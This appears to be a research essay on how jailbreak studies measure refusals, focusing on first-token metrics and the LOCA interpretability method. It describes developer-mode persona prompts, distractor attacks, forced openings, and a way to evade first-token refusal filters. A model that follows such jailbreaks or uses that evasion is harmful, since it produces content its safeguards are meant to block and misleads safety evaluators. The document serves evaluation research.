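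Even a very small chance of changing course adds up over a long reply. If a model had a 0.1% chance of abandoning its refusal at each token, it would do so in about 2% of 20-token replies and about 26% of 300-token replies (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Real models don't have a constant rate, but the example shows why a model that almost always keeps refusing in short replies may not do so in the long replies that many jailbreak prompts ask for. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal, and that the model then tends to continue the harmful content. In their tests the harmful turn came from outside the model, so the result shows that a long refusal gives limited protection, but not how often a model abandons a refusal by itself.

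*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains models to use a special refusal token and reports that the token makes a refusal very likely but does not guarantee one. If P3 can fail for a token whose only purpose is to mark refusals, it can certainly fail for "I".

P3 can also be wrong often enough to matter even without a jailbreak. On requests that were again plain ones, Jordan's phrase check gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

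Since 2024, researchers have also tried to extend the effects of safety training further into the response. Qi and colleagues began this work by training on examples that start with harmful text and then return to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one over 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression of unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across the models tested. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts.

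*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but in its own design the model writes an assessment of the conversation before a token that states its decision. The versions with and without safety training differ throughout the assessment, and they differ most near the decision token. In such a model, the first token is part of the assessment, so a first-token metric misses the decision.

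These methods should make models safer, but they also weaken P3, because a model that can still recover in the middle of a reply may open with "Sure" and go on to refuse. The first token was most informative for models that lacked this ability, and it will probably become less informative as developers fix that weakness.

### What jailbreak prompts change

Most of the evidence for P1 and P2, including the comparisons by Arditi et al. and Burdisso et al., comes from plainly worded prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts of this kind differ mainly in whether the model refuses them, and neither kind puts much constraint on how the response begins.

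A jailbreak prompt usually changes the form of the reply as well as the willingness to give it. It may ask for a story, a character's speech, a translation or a coded message. The first token can then change for either reason, and a metric that reads only this token can't tell which. In the following invented replies, a user makes the same request plainly and then as a diary entry:

| | Plain request | Request for a diary entry |
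|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | "I can't help with that." | "I can't write this entry." |
| Model answers | "Here are the steps." | "I waited until the office was empty." |

"I" perfectly separates the refusal from the answer for the plain request, but doesn't separate them at all for the diary entry. Plain prompts, harmful or harmless, cover only the first column, so no number of them can establish P4.

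The metric can also miss refusals. If a jailbreak prompt asks for a reply in German, the model may refuse with "Ich kann dabei nicht helfen", which a refusal token set made for English would count as a non-refusal. The format of a prompt alone can also have a large effect on the first token. Epifantsev and colleagues found that refusal tokens almost disappeared from the first position when their questions were multiple-choice and told the model to give only a letter.

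Researchers estimate s and f in the earlier formula from plain prompts, then apply them to replies for which both may differ. If a first-person jailbreak format raised Llama's f from 1.7% to 30%, and left s and the refusal rate of about 10% unchanged, the share of "I" openings that are refusals would fall from 87% to about 27%. If the format made every reply open with "I", s and f would both be 1 and the share would equal the refusal rate, so the first token would carry no information about refusal.

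Research on jailbreak detection shows that jailbreak prompts change the first-token distribution. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that benign prompts usually produce one or two likely candidates for the first token, and that the distribution looks different when the prompt is an attack. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's confidence as the probability of the most likely first token. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, confidence was generally lower for jailbreak prompts than for benign ones.

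However, this change did not always go in the same direction. Chen and colleagues measured how well low confidence alone identifies a jailbreak prompt, using an AUC score in which 0.5 is chance and a value below 0.5 means that jailbreak prompts tend to produce higher confidence. For prompts optimised by an automated search, the score was about 0.89 on Llama-2-7B but 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. For handwritten jailbreak prompts, the scores on the same three models were 0.92, 0.43 and 0.55. Because the effect of a jailbreak prompt on the first token depends on both the model and the kind of jailbreak, no single correction would fit every case.

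These are older models, and both papers compare jailbreak prompts with benign prompts instead of with the original harmful requests. They also measure the shape of the distribution rather than the meaning of the reply, so they can't show how often a first-token metric mislabels a jailbreak. But they do undermine the assumption that numbers from plain prompts carry over to jailbreak prompts. Kumar and Ahuja come closer to testing P4, since they compare replies to original and jailbreak prompts and find the same first word in about 10% of pairs. A full test would estimate s and f separately for each model and each kind of jailbreak, with labels from a judge that reads the whole reply.

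## When the jailbreak and the original prompt get the same first token

Kumar and Ahuja ran into this problem while studying why individual jailbreak prompts succeed. Earlier explanations covered all jailbreaks at once, for instance by proposing that they make a request look less harmful to the model. Kumar and Ahuja suspected that different jailbreaks work in different ways, so their method, LOCA, explains one successful jailbreak at a time by finding the smallest set of activation changes that restores the refusal. If strengthening two concepts inside the model brings the refusal back, the weakness of those concepts may explain why the jailbreak worked. LOCA uses the first token to test whether the refusal has returned.

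### How LOCA restores a refusal

LOCA builds on activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes this method as an experiment with two prompts and three passes through the model. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". In the third pass, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower pass. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

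LOCA copies activations from the original prompt, which the model refuses, into the jailbreak prompt, which it answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching in this direction shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. To find which are necessary, a researcher has to copy activations from the jailbreak prompt into the original and see which ones break the refusal. The changes LOCA finds are therefore enough to restore a refusal, but other changes may also restore it.

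Jailbreak prompts complicate the procedure because they can be much longer than the original, so their tokens don't line up. LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request until the lengths match. (Pairing the tokens at random worked about as well, which Kumar and Ahuja find counterintuitive.) Copying whole activations would also explain very little, because each one mixes many kinds of information. LOCA copies only the part that lies along a single concept direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. If h_J is an activation in the jailbreak prompt, h_O its counterpart in the original prompt and v a direction of length 1, then

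new h_J = h_J + [(h_O − h_J) · v] v

The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has more than 125,000 directions, and a jailbreak prompt can have hundreds of tokens, which makes tens of millions of possible first changes. LOCA estimates their effects from a gradient. With P and Q again standing for the first-token distributions of the original and the jailbreak prompt, the estimate is

change in D(P ‖ Q) ≈ (slope of D(P ‖ Q) along v) × [(h_O − h_J) · v]

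LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction in KL divergence, recalculates, and repeats this up to 20 times. In one example, Llama had answered a request about weapons after the prompt put it in a "developer mode". LOCA first strengthened a concept that is active after harmful requests, which left the divergence at 0.77. It then weakened a concept linked to requests for code, which reduced the divergence to 0.04 and made the top token the same as in the refusal.

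Across 28,000 such changes, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.81. This supports the approximation, but both are first-token divergences, so the comparison doesn't test whether the rest of the reply became a refusal.

Kumar and Ahuja report four metrics:

- the KL divergence, averaged over the successive changes
- the gap between the original and the jailbreak prompt in the logit of the refusal's first token, averaged in the same way
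- the number of changes needed before the top token matches that of the original refusal
- the refusal rate, which is the share of pairs whose top tokens match after all the changes

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, because agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. This helps less with LOCA's four metrics, because they all use the model's output at the same position, so an ambiguous first token can make all four misleading at once.

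The jailbreaks come from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), who describe their dataset in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* as 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods. Of these prompts, 300 are plain harmful requests, and the rest are the same requests in each of the 35 attack styles. Kumar and Ahuja generated greedy replies of up to 512 tokens and labelled them with the judge from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on language models. They kept the pairs in which only the jailbreak prompt got harmful content, and drew 50 at random for the main evaluation.

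Under the first-token rule, LOCA restored refusals in early layers with an average of six to eight changes in Llama-3.1-8B and 12 to 16 in Gemma-2-2B. The refusal rate reached 100% at layer 7 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, often failed to restore the refusal even with 20 changes.

### Pairs that match from the start

Some pairs meet the test before LOCA changes anything. Among pairs with a refused original and a successful jailbreak, Kumar and Ahuja counted how often the two replies began with the same word:

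| Model | Pairs | Same first word | Share | Expected number in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,018 | 102 | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,504 | 82 | 5.5% | 2.7 |

The last column assumes that the evaluation samples resemble the full set of pairs. If they do, a sample of 50 Llama pairs has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one pair with a shared first word.

These counts are based on normalised words, while LOCA's refusal rate is based on tokens, so the counts could be too low or too high. "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" begin with different words, but many tokenizers start both with the token "I". Normalising usually removes differences such as capital letters, so two replies can also share a first word but have different first tokens. Since so many refusals begin with "I" or "I'm", the counts may well be too low, but confirming this would require counting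 tokens.

For Llama, the 10% is much higher than the 1.7% of non-refusals that opened with "I" when Epifantsev and colleagues asked plain questions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and a shared first word doesn't have to be "I". Still, a researcher who estimated the error from plain questions would have expected far fewer collisions.

The shared openings also cluster by attack. Most jailbreak methods in the dataset rarely or never produce one, while the few that do tend to produce it in a large share of their pairs. The overall percentage therefore depends on which attacks succeed. In Kirch and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the most successful style, a developer-mode prompt, worked about 40% of the time, compared with 8% across the whole dataset, so it supplied about five times as many successful pairs as an average style. The most successful style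 for Gemma-7B was a request for a Wikipedia article with a title, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it was an instruction to begin with a harmless-looking phrase. Shared openings could therefore be much more or less common when the same dataset is used on other models, and a study limited to one of the affected attacks could find a shared first word in most of its pairs.

### The score for doing nothing

With no change to the models, the first-token rule would give a refusal rate of about 10% for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma, even though the judge counted every pair in the filtered set as a successful jailbreak. A method's refusal rate should be compared with this baseline instead of with zero.

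Let s be the share of pairs that match from the start, and q the share of the remaining pairs in which a method produces a match. If the method doesn't undo any of the initial matches, then

reported refusal rate = s + (1 − s) q

If s is 10%, a reported rate of 28% means that the method produced a match in 20% of the pairs that didn't already match. A reported rate of 10% means that it produced no new matches. If the reported rate is 100%, q is also 100% and no correction is needed, but the rate still doesn't show what happened in the pairs that matched from the start. Their replies could be just as harmful as before.

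Shared first tokens inflate the scores of weak methods more than those of strong ones. The reported gap between two methods is (1 − s)(q₁ − q₂), which is smaller than the gap on the remaining pairs, q₁ − q₂. This error therefore slightly understates LOCA's advantage over less effective methods.

The number of changes has the opposite problem. A pair that matches from the start needs no changes, so LOCA would give it an empty explanation even though the jailbreak still works. These zeros lower the average and make explanations look shorter than they are. If the average over all Llama pairs is 6 and 10% of them count as zero, the other pairs average 6.7. If the program checks for a match only after the first change, the affected pairs count as one each and the others average about 6.6.

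Kumar and Ahuja also note that when the tokens match, the KL divergence is very small, so LOCA has no way to bring about an actual refusal. This is often true, but it doesn't follow from the match itself. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of almost 1 after the original prompt. The sum in the divergence then reduces to a single term:

D(P ‖ Q) ≈ −ln Q("I")

If the jailbreak prompt also gives "I" a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 0.01. But "I" can still be the top token at a probability of 0.55, where the divergence is 0.60, or at 0.30, where it is 1.20. In another run on the developer-mode example, at layer 3, LOCA got a match when the divergence fell from 0.77 to 0.40. A pair of prompts can therefore share a top token from the start and still have a larger divergence than a pair that counts as restored under LOCA.

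The slope of D(P ‖ Q) with respect to the logit of a token t is Q(t) − P(t). If the jailbreak prompt gives "I" a probability of 0.02, the slope for "I" is about −0.98, so LOCA gets a strong signal to make "I" more likely. At 0.99 the slope is −0.01, so the signal is about a hundred times weaker and every candidate change has an estimated effect close to zero. At 0.30 the signal is still strong, but LOCA would be optimising the wrong thing, because making "I" more likely doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal when the harmful reply also begins with "I".

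When the jailbreak and the original prompt get the same first token, the list of concepts that LOCA returns can be empty or unrelated to why the model complied. This is a problem because LOCA is meant to explain individual jailbreaks, whereas small errors may be tolerable in an average.

### Three causes of a shared token

A successful jailbreak reply can start with the same token as a refusal because the model does refuse at first. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's two printed examples, the reply declines the request and then answers it in developer mode. The first token correctly indicates that this reply starts with a refusal, but it is a mistake to classify the whole reply as a refusal on that basis.

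The same first token can also begin either a refusal or an offer of help, as "I" does in "I cannot" and "I can help". Even a reply that begins "I can help" may go on to decline. When Howard and colleagues instruct a model to find where a reply starts to decline, they give the example "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews". The refusal starts at "but", since the first clause is an offer. Similarly, in the developer-mode example, the model's answer to the original prompt begins "I understand you're asking" and declines only later in the sentence.

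The remaining cause is an instruction in the prompt about how to begin. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of why safety training fails, describes several attacks of this kind. One asks for an encyclopedia article that starts with "Title:", and another has the model put the name of a character, "AIM:", before its answers. These openings wouldn't normally match the start of a refusal. A required opening leads to a shared first token only if it starts like the model's refusals, either by chance or because the prompt's writer chose it for that reason. Someone trying to get past a filter that looks for refusals in the first token could ask for an answer in the first person.

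In Kumar and Ahuja's other example, the jailbroken reply and the original refusal both start with the token "I", which is a numeral in the first and a pronoun in the second. The jailbreak prompt sets three short writing tasks, numbered with Roman numerals. The first and third ask for verse on harmless subjects, and the second asks for a prose answer to the harmful request. The prompt also tells the model to start with the numeral and title of the first task. The model leaves out the title but keeps the numeral, so its reply begins with "I.", continues with a harmless poem, and gives the harmful answer under "II." Its refusal of the original prompt began with "I cannot".

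The table compares these two replies with a third, invented one, in which the model does the harmless tasks and refuses the harmful one:

| Reply | First token | Text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the original prompt | "I" | "cannot", then the rest of the refusal |
| Successful jailbreak | "I" | a full stop, a poem, then the harmful answer |
| Refusal of the second task only | "I" | a full stop, a poem, then a refusal |

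A developer would probably want the model to write the invented reply. That reply, the successful jailbreak, and a refusal of all three tasks with "I cannot help with this" would all start with the same token, so the first-token rule counts each reply as a refusal.

If the prompt numbered the tasks 1, 2 and 3 instead, the successful jailbreak would open with "1", and the rule would correctly count it as a non-refusal. But the rule would also count the invented reply as a non-refusal, even though the model refused the harmful second task. Replacing the numerals removes the collision but doesn't make the metric better at detecting refusals of that task.

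This prompt has the same structure as an attack that *Jailbroken* calls "distractors", in which the harmful request sits inside the second of three unrelated requests. In Kirch and colleagues' tests of 32 prompt styles, distractors had the fourth-highest success rate on Llama-3.1-8B and the second-highest on Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping such prompts as oddities would therefore exclude one of the most effective attacks.

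Kumar and Ahuja also report anecdotally that the HarmBench judge tends to misclassify some of these successful replies as harmless. The judge's instructions, which Kirch and colleagues reprint, require harmful content to be "unambiguous and non-minimal" and exclude very short instances. A few lines of prose between two poems may not meet that standard. If so, the counts of shared first words are too low, because they include only jailbreaks that the judge labelled as successful. For instance, if the judge missed 20 successes with a shared first word, the corrected Llama figure would rise from 102 of 1,018 (10.0%) to 122 of 1,038 (11.8%).

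Kirch and colleagues compared HarmBench with another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, and found a rank correlation of 0.82. But they compared attack success rates for whole combinations of dataset and model, and two judges can agree on which attacks succeed most often while both missing the same kind of reply.

### How well the defence holds up

Kumar and Ahuja call the first-token objective the main limitation of their approach but argue that it does not undermine their results. Shared first tokens are rare, the jailbreak method largely predicts where they occur, and LOCA still outperforms the alternatives when a judge reads full responses.

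The low frequency of pairs with a shared first word is a good reason to trust the main result. Even if all these pairs were false refusals, a reported refusal rate of 100% for Llama would fall only to about 90%, provided the other matches were real refusals. The two earlier methods would not catch up, because their scores include the same pairs. The argument is weaker for a result that depends on a difference of a few percentage points, or for a study with a different mix of attacks.

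Whether an error counts as rare also depends on the denominator. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that try many variations of a prompt, looked for refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each reply. A judge labelled at most 0.57% of the replies with such a phrase as successful jailbreaks. The paper reasonably concludes that this error is too small to affect its refusal rates, which range from 31.8% to 97.3%. But the 0.57% is a share of apparent refusals, so it is not directly comparable to Kumar and Ahuja's 10%, which is a share of successful jailbreaks.

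The difference is large when few attacks succeed. The 0.57% comes from a Qwen model that gave a refusal phrase in 96.3% of its replies, so successful jailbreaks with such a phrase made up 0.55% of all replies. Even if all of the remaining 3.7% were successes too, the share of successes that began with an apparent refusal would be 0.55 / (0.55 + 3.7), or about 13%. An error that hardly changes the refusal rate can therefore affect a substantial part of the successful jailbreaks, which are the only ones LOCA is meant to explain.

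The method predicts the collisions, which is useful in practice, but researchers don't need to rely on it. LOCA computes both first-token distributions before it makes any changes, so it can identify matching pairs without extra computation. Leaving these pairs out or reporting them separately would remove the do-nothing baseline from the refusal rate. Kumar and Ahuja also propose comparing the first several tokens instead of one.

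However, filtering would not catch collisions that LOCA itself creates. Its objective rewards any change that makes "I" more likely, and a patched reply that opens with "I can explain" satisfies the first-token rule as well as one that opens with "I cannot". Predictable errors are also harder to average out than random ones. If most successful replies to one attack share a first token with a refusal, testing more prompts of the same kind will make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

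Kumar and Ahuja's full-response check addresses this concern most directly. They took a random subset of 50 samples for Llama, made all 20 changes with each of the three methods, generated the replies and had the HarmBench judge label them. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other two methods at every layer they tested. Since the judge's labels are based on more than the first token, this is evidence that LOCA's changes affect the content of the replies, not just their openings.

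A random sample of 50 pairs would contain only about five with a shared first token, so the result mostly reflects the other 45. The order of the methods is also a poor test of this error. As the formula for the reported refusal rate shows, initial matches add the same amount to every method's score and shrink the gaps between them without changing the order, so the ranking could stay the same even if every initial match were a false refusal.

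The sample also limits how precisely the check can measure each method. With 50 replies, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing several layers with the same prompts helps only a little, because the results aren't independent. Kumar and Ahuja ran the check only on Llama because of the computing it requires, so it doesn't cover Gemma, where LOCA needed about twice as many changes in early layers.

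A jailbreak can also fail without the model refusing. Twenty changes to a model's activations could make it ramble or answer a different question, and the judge in LOCA's check would label such a reply unsuccessful. The label alone therefore can't distinguish a restored refusal from a damaged reply. Kirch and colleagues, who also altered activations to make models more or less compliant, guarded against this by requiring at least 90% of the responses to pass a basic check of sentence structure. For their main experiments, they also required the model's score on a general knowledge test to stay about the same.

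A more targeted check would be fairly small, since only 184 pairs across the two models share a first word. Someone could read the replies to those jailbreak prompts before and after LOCA's changes and count how many of the matches are refusals, harmful answers or neither.

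## Refusals that are followed by harmful content

The Roman numeral in Kumar and Ahuja's first example matched the start of a refusal only because they are spelled the same. In their other example, the model does refuse, but then gives the harmful answer anyway. Researchers disagree about whether such a reply is a refusal, so two studies can have different labels for it without either being mistaken.

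A response is a refusal followed by compliance if the assistant declines a request and then fulfils it later in the same response. The assistant must decline rather than only give a warning, and the content that follows must be what the user asked for, not a safer substitute.

### Similar responses with different labels

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick a colleague into giving away a password, and a fake login page to go with it. The table lists five invented replies. The last column labels each reply using the definitions behind WildGuard, a model that identifies harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

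| Response type | Invented reply | First token | Refusal for WildGuard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal followed by compliance | "I cannot help with that." The email and the page follow. | "I" | no |
| Disclaimer before compliance | "This is illegal." The email and the page follow. | "This" | no |
| Refusal of part of the request | "Here is the email." The model then declines to make the page. | "Here" | yes |
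| Refusal with a safe alternative | "I cannot write this, but here is how to recognise such an email." | "I" | yes |
| Willing start, then a refusal | "Sure, I can help with emails, but not with one that steals a password." | "Sure" | yes |

If "I" is the only refusal token, a first-token metric matches WildGuard's definitions on the disclaimer and the safe alternative, but not on the other three.

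In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) defined refusals in their instructions to human annotators. A refusal can be direct, redirect the user to something else, or be selective, with the model doing some tasks and declining others. Under these instructions, "refusal then compliance" does not count as a refusal, nor do disclaimers followed by an answer or answers hidden in a story or a role. The WildGuard model is still in use, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026) includes it as a filter for harmful requests.

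Three people labelled each response in WildGuard's test set. Their agreement on refusal was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. Refusal therefore seems easier to judge, although these figures cover all responses, and agreement may be lower on those that contain both a refusal and harmful content.

The most debatable of these rules covers selective refusals. In one of the annotators' worked examples, a user asks about the science and history of explosive devices. The model explains the science but declines to discuss the history, and the response counts as a refusal. By the same rule, a reply that supplies the trick email but not the login page is also a refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses the opposite rule, instructing a judge to count partial compliance as compliance if it includes harmful details. That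 seems better for measuring jailbreaks, since the user has obtained the email. But Rao and colleagues also wanted to detect models that refuse harmless requests, and recording partial refusals makes sense for that purpose.

A safe alternative can also be hard to distinguish from partial compliance. Li and colleagues separate the two by comparing the content with the request. If a user asks for a phishing email, advice on spotting such emails is a safe alternative because the user didn't ask for it, but a draft with the link left blank is partial compliance because it is a recognisable part of what they asked for.

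WildGuard's instructions have no separate entry for a reply that starts willingly and then declines, but such a reply fits the description of a direct refusal. Howard and colleagues label the stance of the first clause separately from the response as a whole. In one of their examples, a reply offers help and then declines to write something based on a stereotype. Its opening is labelled compliant, although a panel of judges had already classified the whole response as a refusal.

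Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, wrote six rulings for difficult cases in labeling more than 9,000 replies. None covers a refusal followed by compliance, but two cover similar cases. A disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content counts as compliance because the model produced the content. A reply that delivers the content through a jailbreak persona also counts as compliance. By the same reasoning, a reply that refuses and then provides the content would count as compliance too. Lee and Kondor label a reply a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable details, even if the model never declines.

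*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) instead defines a refusal by its wording. A response counts as a refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if the model then complies. This definition suits a study of what makes a model produce refusal statements, but it would be a poor measure of safety by itself. The paper uses a separate classifier to label harmful responses.

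### The two-persona reply, step by step

In Kumar and Ahuja's example, the jailbreak prompt tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and act as a different model in a developer mode, then repeats the harmful request. The reply opens with two sentences of standard refusal, followed by a label for the developer-mode output. After the label, the persona agrees to the request and starts to answer it.

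After processing the prompt, the model gives "I" a high probability as the first token. The first-token metric counts this as the start of a refusal, which is correct so far because the next words are "cannot fulfill your request".

After the model refuses, the prompt still calls for an answer from the persona, so the model is likely to write the persona's label next and then an answer. The tendency to continue in the same way, which normally keeps a refusal going, now makes the harmful answer more likely. The model can therefore be almost certain to comply later even when it is almost certain to start with a refusal.

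Let a be the probability that a reply to a given prompt opens with a refusal. Let c be the probability that a reply with such an opening never fulfils the request, and d the probability that a reply with a different opening still turns out to be a refusal. The probability that the whole response is a refusal is then

P(refusal) = a c + (1 − a) d

Suppose a model's response begins with a refusal token 95% of the time, both for a plain request and for a two-persona prompt, and that 20% of the responses that begin differently are also refusals. If 99% of the responses that begin with a refusal token are refusals overall, as might happen with the plain request, the model refuses about 95% of the time. If only 5% are, as might happen with the two-persona prompt, it refuses about 6% of the time. A first-token metric can at best estimate how often responses begin with a refusal token, which is the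 same for both prompts. Better token lists or more precise probabilities would improve that estimate but wouldn't show how many of those responses are refusals overall.

Checking a few more tokens would not help either. If "I" were a Roman numeral, the second token would make that clear, but here the second token is "cannot", and the rest of the sentence makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Scoring the whole phrase "I cannot" or using phrase matching would also fail.

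Kumar and Ahuja's proposed comparison of several tokens would detect a difference in this pair because the original refusal begins "I understand", but that difference is only between two ways of refusing. A complete refusal that began "I cannot" would fail the same comparison. LOCA would therefore search for changes that turn "cannot" into "understand", and it could find them without affecting what the persona writes afterwards.

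The printed reply counts as compliance under both WildGuard's definitions and Lee and Kondor's persona ruling. If the persona had produced only mild content, Lee and Kondor would count the reply as a refusal, even with the same text up to the label, so the verdict depends on what comes after the refusal.

### Refusal and harm as separate questions

Arditi and colleagues avoid a single label by giving each response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", at any point. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, rates the response as safe. They print examples for the two combinations in which the scores seem to conflict:

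| | Rated safe (safety score 1) | Rated unsafe (safety score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase (refusal score 1) | ordinary refusal | Qwen 72B declines to write a script, then outlines the steps |
| No refusal phrase (refusal score 0) | Llama-3 70B corrects a false premise; Gemma 7B gives a harmless recipe | ordinary compliance |

These examples come from models in which Arditi and colleagues had disabled the refusal direction, not from jailbreak prompts. They show that all four combinations can occur, but not how often they occur under a jailbreak.

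The Qwen reply responds to a request for a script to gain unauthorised access to a facility. It begins "As an AI language model" and declines to provide the script, but then offers a general outline and starts to write it. Since "As" is in Qwen's refusal token set, a first-token metric would probably count this reply as a refusal too.

In the Llama example, the user asks for proof that the Earth is flat. The model begins "I'm happy to help!" and then explains that no such proof exists. The reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful content, and this kind of correction counts as compliance under WildGuard's definitions. But its first token is almost certainly "I", so a first-token metric would count it as a refusal, even though the model neither refuses nor opens as if it were going to.

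The Gemma reply to a request for instructions for making an explosive is a recipe made mostly from bath products. WildGuard's instructions include a nearly identical mix-up as an example of incorrect compliance, which is not a refusal because the model shows no sign of declining.

A study that publishes only the average of each score loses the connection between them. If r is the share of responses with a refusal phrase and h the share with harmful content, then the share with both can be anywhere in this range:

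max(0, r + h − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(r, h)

With a refusal rate of 65% and a harmful rate of 30%, the share of responses that contain a refusal phrase and are also harmful could be anything from 0 to 30%. A researcher who has both labels for every response can count the four combinations without further judging.

Changing the definition of refusal can also move a response to a different cell. *Which Words a Model Fears* would put the two-persona reply in the upper right cell, with a refusal and harmful content. WildGuard's definitions would put it in the lower right and reserve the upper right for selective refusals in which the rest of the response is harmful.

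A judge's instructions can prevent any response from being recorded as both a refusal and harmful. Rao and colleagues had human annotators label every response for both refusal and harm, but they asked GPT-4 to judge harm only if the response did not refuse. A reply that supplied the trick email but declined to make the login page could therefore count as a refusal and never be labeled for harm.

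OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already describes a classifier instructed to judge separately whether a message is a refusal and whether it contains harmful content, with answer options that combine the two. The classifier helped to train GPT-4 by rewarding the right kind of response. The report also gives a simplified version with four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, and a safe response that isn't a refusal. A refusal followed by harmful content would fit both a refusal category and the disallowed content category.

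*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the harm label with two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a response is a violation if either score is 2. A refusal followed by usable instructions would get 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it would be a violation.

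This scheme still depends on first recognising mixed responses. Maple and colleagues check for refusals first and give a clear refusal 0 on both scores. If the refusal detector classified the two-persona reply as a clear refusal because of its opening, the reply would get 0 on both scores despite the harmful answer.

Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed more on the final verdict (agreement of 0.88) than on the separate judgements of legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). Reviewers can score a component differently and still reach the same verdict, for instance when one gives enablement a 0 and another gives it a 1.

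### A refusal inside a story

A prompt might ask for a crime story in which a locksmith explains how to open a certain safe. In the model's story, the locksmith first says "I cannot help you", then changes his mind and gives a working explanation. Phrase matching counts this as a refusal, although only the fictional locksmith refused.

The definitions handle this case well. *Which Words a Model Fears* requires the assistant itself to decline, so the locksmith's line doesn't count as a refusal. Lee and Kondor label fiction with harmful specifics as compliance. Rao and colleagues showed their annotators a similar worked example, in which a model places abusive emails inside a story about an alien. The correct labels were "not a refusal" and "harmful".

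A first-token metric would go wrong too if the locksmith narrated and the story opened with "I", like the diary entry.

The definitions give different results when the locksmith in the story never explains anything. Lee and Kondor would probably call the story a refusal, since it stays on topic but lacks the details. Under WildGuard's definitions, it looks more like a poor attempt at the task, which counts as compliance. The user gets no harmful content either way, so the choice of definition affects the refusal rate but not the attack success rate.

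### A refusal followed by useless instructions

A model can also decline and then give instructions that don't work. If fulfilling a request requires usable content, the response is still a refusal. WildGuard's definitions don't require the answer to be any good, so under them the same response is compliance.

StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, which Yamaguchi and colleagues reprint, fall between these positions. A response with nothing relevant to the request counts as a refusal. Otherwise, the judge rates how convincing and specific the relevant content is, and warnings should not normally change the score. This works for vague or irrelevant text but is less suited to false instructions, which can be both specific and convincing.

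Under Maple and colleagues' rules, a refusal could change the verdict on instructions too poor to score 2 for enablement. If the model presents them as a routine answer, legitimization is 2 and the response is a violation. If the model condemns the request before giving the same instructions, the condemnation lowers legitimization to 0 and the response passes. A refusal doesn't change the verdict on working instructions, because they score 2 for enablement either way.

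Whether the content would work matters most for an attack success rate, and is also the hardest thing to assess, because the judge needs to know the subject. A study that doesn't check this should describe its successes as attempts to answer, since some may be useless to the user.

### Partial help by design

Some developers now train models to give partial help. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the model's output instead of the intent behind the request. During training, the model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gains reward for helping directly or indirectly. Comparisons of GPT-5, which had this training, with the earlier o3 found that the method made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. GPT-5 replaced outright refusals with safe redirections and partial answers without actionable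 detail.

The result is often a reply that declines and then gives something close to what the user asked for, such as "I can't give instructions for opening this safe, but in general such locks have these weaknesses". Under WildGuard's definitions, this is a redirecting refusal if the model clearly avoids the specific question. Li and colleagues would call it partial compliance if the weaknesses are a recognisable part of the task. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, covers almost exactly this wording and counts the reply as compliance only if the general principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

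The ruling in *SomaliBench Eval* is the most useful of these because it depends on what the user can do with the answer. By that test, Arditi and colleagues' Qwen example is less clear-cut. The model declines to write a script and then offers a "general outline". Llama Guard 2 rated the response unsafe, but someone who considered the outline too vague to help could reasonably call the response a refusal with some background information.

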